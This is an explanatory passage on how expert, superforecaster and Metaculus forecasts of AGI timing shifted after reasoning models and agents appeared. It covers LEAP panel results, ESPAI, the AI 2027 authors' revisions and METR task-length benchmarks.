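|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The averages for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 people in those groups who completed both waves. About 74% of them stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The share of these experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

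In the nine months when agents were improving fastest, the panel came to expect somewhat larger effects from AI, though nearly as many people sharply lowered their forecasts as sharply raised them. But the question is about impact, so someone could raise her forecast because she now expects companies to adopt AI more quickly, without changing her date for AGI.

### LEAP's date of 2050

In spring 2026 the panel also answered a question about AGI itself, defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

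The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, which they gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the chance is about 40% by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50) and about 60% by 2065 (0.80 × 0.75), with even odds around 2057. These figures are rough because they combine median answers to two questions, and those medians may come from different people.

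The institute has published no earlier results for this question, so LEAP can't be used to tell whether the expected date of AGI has moved. ESPAI is a poor baseline because it asked different people about different things. LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do physical work and may cost more than a person, so in those respects it is easier to build than HLMI. Yet LEAP's experts gave a later date in 2026 than ESPAI's respondents gave in 2024. The differences between the surveys are a more likely explanation for this than experts becoming much more doubtful about AGI just as agents became useful.

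The wording may also make LEAP's date later, since AGI counts only when a majority of the panel agrees that it has arrived. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 might answer 2050 if she thinks most of the panel won't agree until then.

This kind of question has already caused confusion. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow could still answer 23% if she expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. After forum users complained about the wording in *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected it in that post and in its report. When Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarised the panel's findings on his blog that December,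 he still gave the figure as a 23% chance.

His summary also shows wide disagreement among the panelists. In the 2025 waves, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. Industry leaders were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, decades before the panel's median forecast.

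One of LEAP's questions concerns agents directly. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, in hours of skilled human work. When the survey wave opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so about 84% of the growth that the median expert expected by December had appeared within three weeks.

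The superforecasters expected nearly the same figure, 3.5 hours. This is only one benchmark of software tasks, but it suggests that people who follow AI closely were still underestimating agents in spring 2026. Most of them had answered, or could have answered, before METR published the result, so any effect on their dates for AGI would appear only in a later survey wave.

### Forecasters who moved in both directions

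Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, revise their forecasts in public, and those forecasts haven't moved steadily towards earlier dates. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. By November 2025, all three had moved their medians for strong AGI two to four years later than when they published the scenario that April. They made these revisions in the same year that o3 and the first widely used agents came out.

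The forecasts then reversed direction and moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. An automated coder exists once an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone comes well before strong AGI, so Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median is consistent with his previous median of 2030 for strong AGI. In its next update, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and said it was somewhat more confident because its evidence had improved.

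The direction of the change therefore depends on the starting point. In the forum discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a commenter noted that the AI Futures forecasts now lay between their original positions and those of late 2025. The forecasters appeared more cautious in April 2026 than in April 2025, but less cautious than in November 2025.

New models can move informed people's forecasts in opposite directions, because only the unexpected part of the news should change a forecast. Suppose one researcher expects an AI agent to complete two-hour tasks by the end of the year and another expects eight-hour tasks. If the best agent manages four-hour tasks, the first should move her date for AGI earlier and the second should move his later. *AI 2027* predicted extremely fast progress, so a year of merely fast progress could push its dates later, even though the same year would have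 been faster than most ESPAI respondents expected.

Some revisions come from further thought rather than new models. Another forecaster in the same discussion placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected himself after rechecking his numbers. He said he had moved to slightly later dates mainly because he had thought more carefully, and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

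Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can register predictions, changed much more. Sarma and colleagues say that its estimates for "weak" and "strong" AGI fell from 50 years away to five years from 2025, even where the definition requires robotics. They combine questions with different criteria and give no starting date for the 50-year estimate, so it's unclear how much of the change came after o1-preview. Much of it may have come earlier, since they also say that expert forecasts in general shifted towards the near term over the previous five years.

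The methods that agree on earlier dates aren't very independent, which weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that agreement between independent methods makes the shift more convincing. The first version of the AI Futures model used METR's measurements of coding agents to predict the automated coder, LEAP's panelists made forecasts about METR's measurements, and Metaculus forecasters can read both. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to ordinary work, several of these forecasts could be wrong in the same direction.

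### How much of the change came from the new models?

ESPAI doesn't show how much reasoning models changed researchers' forecasts. Its last two waves were about 14 months apart, and o1-preview was available for only the last three of those months. If the forecast moved at a steady pace, about one year of the five-year change would have come after o1-preview's release. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to five, since nobody asked respondents why they gave the dates they did. The forecast also moved more slowly than before, by five years in the 14 months after October 2023 compared with 12 or 13 in the roughly 15 months before.

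ESPAI has no data yet on how beliefs changed with agents, because its latest answers are from December 2024. LEAP covers the relevant period but began after o3, so it has no record of how its members reacted when reasoning models arrived. Over its first nine months, expected impact rose slightly on average. The AI Futures forecasts are the most clearly linked to agents, because the model behind them used METR's measurements of coding tasks as an input, but they represent the views of a few people who already expected AGI soon.

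One-off studies can't measure change, but they can show which disagreements remained after the new models came out. Field and colleagues interviewed their 25 researchers almost a year after o1-preview was released. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they still disagreed about basic questions of timing. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 52.4% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, and only 3.9% thought that nobody could build it. The poll was small and had no earlier wave for comparison, but it shows that doubts about current methods had not disappeared.

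The evidence is consistent with a modest effect from reasoning models and agents, on top of a larger change that began around the time of ChatGPT. It is also consistent with a large effect that published surveys have missed, because AI Impacts last surveyed a large sample of researchers before the most capable agents existed.

No survey series tracks AI-ethics researchers. ESPAI's 2024 wave again left out FAccT and AIES, and the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't list ethics researchers as a group on its panel. Safety researchers were polled in 2024 and 2026, but the two polls aren't comparable, so we don't know whether the new models made the two communities' beliefs more or less alike. A new survey could record what both groups believe now that agents have arrived, but it would have no answers from early 2024 to compare them with.
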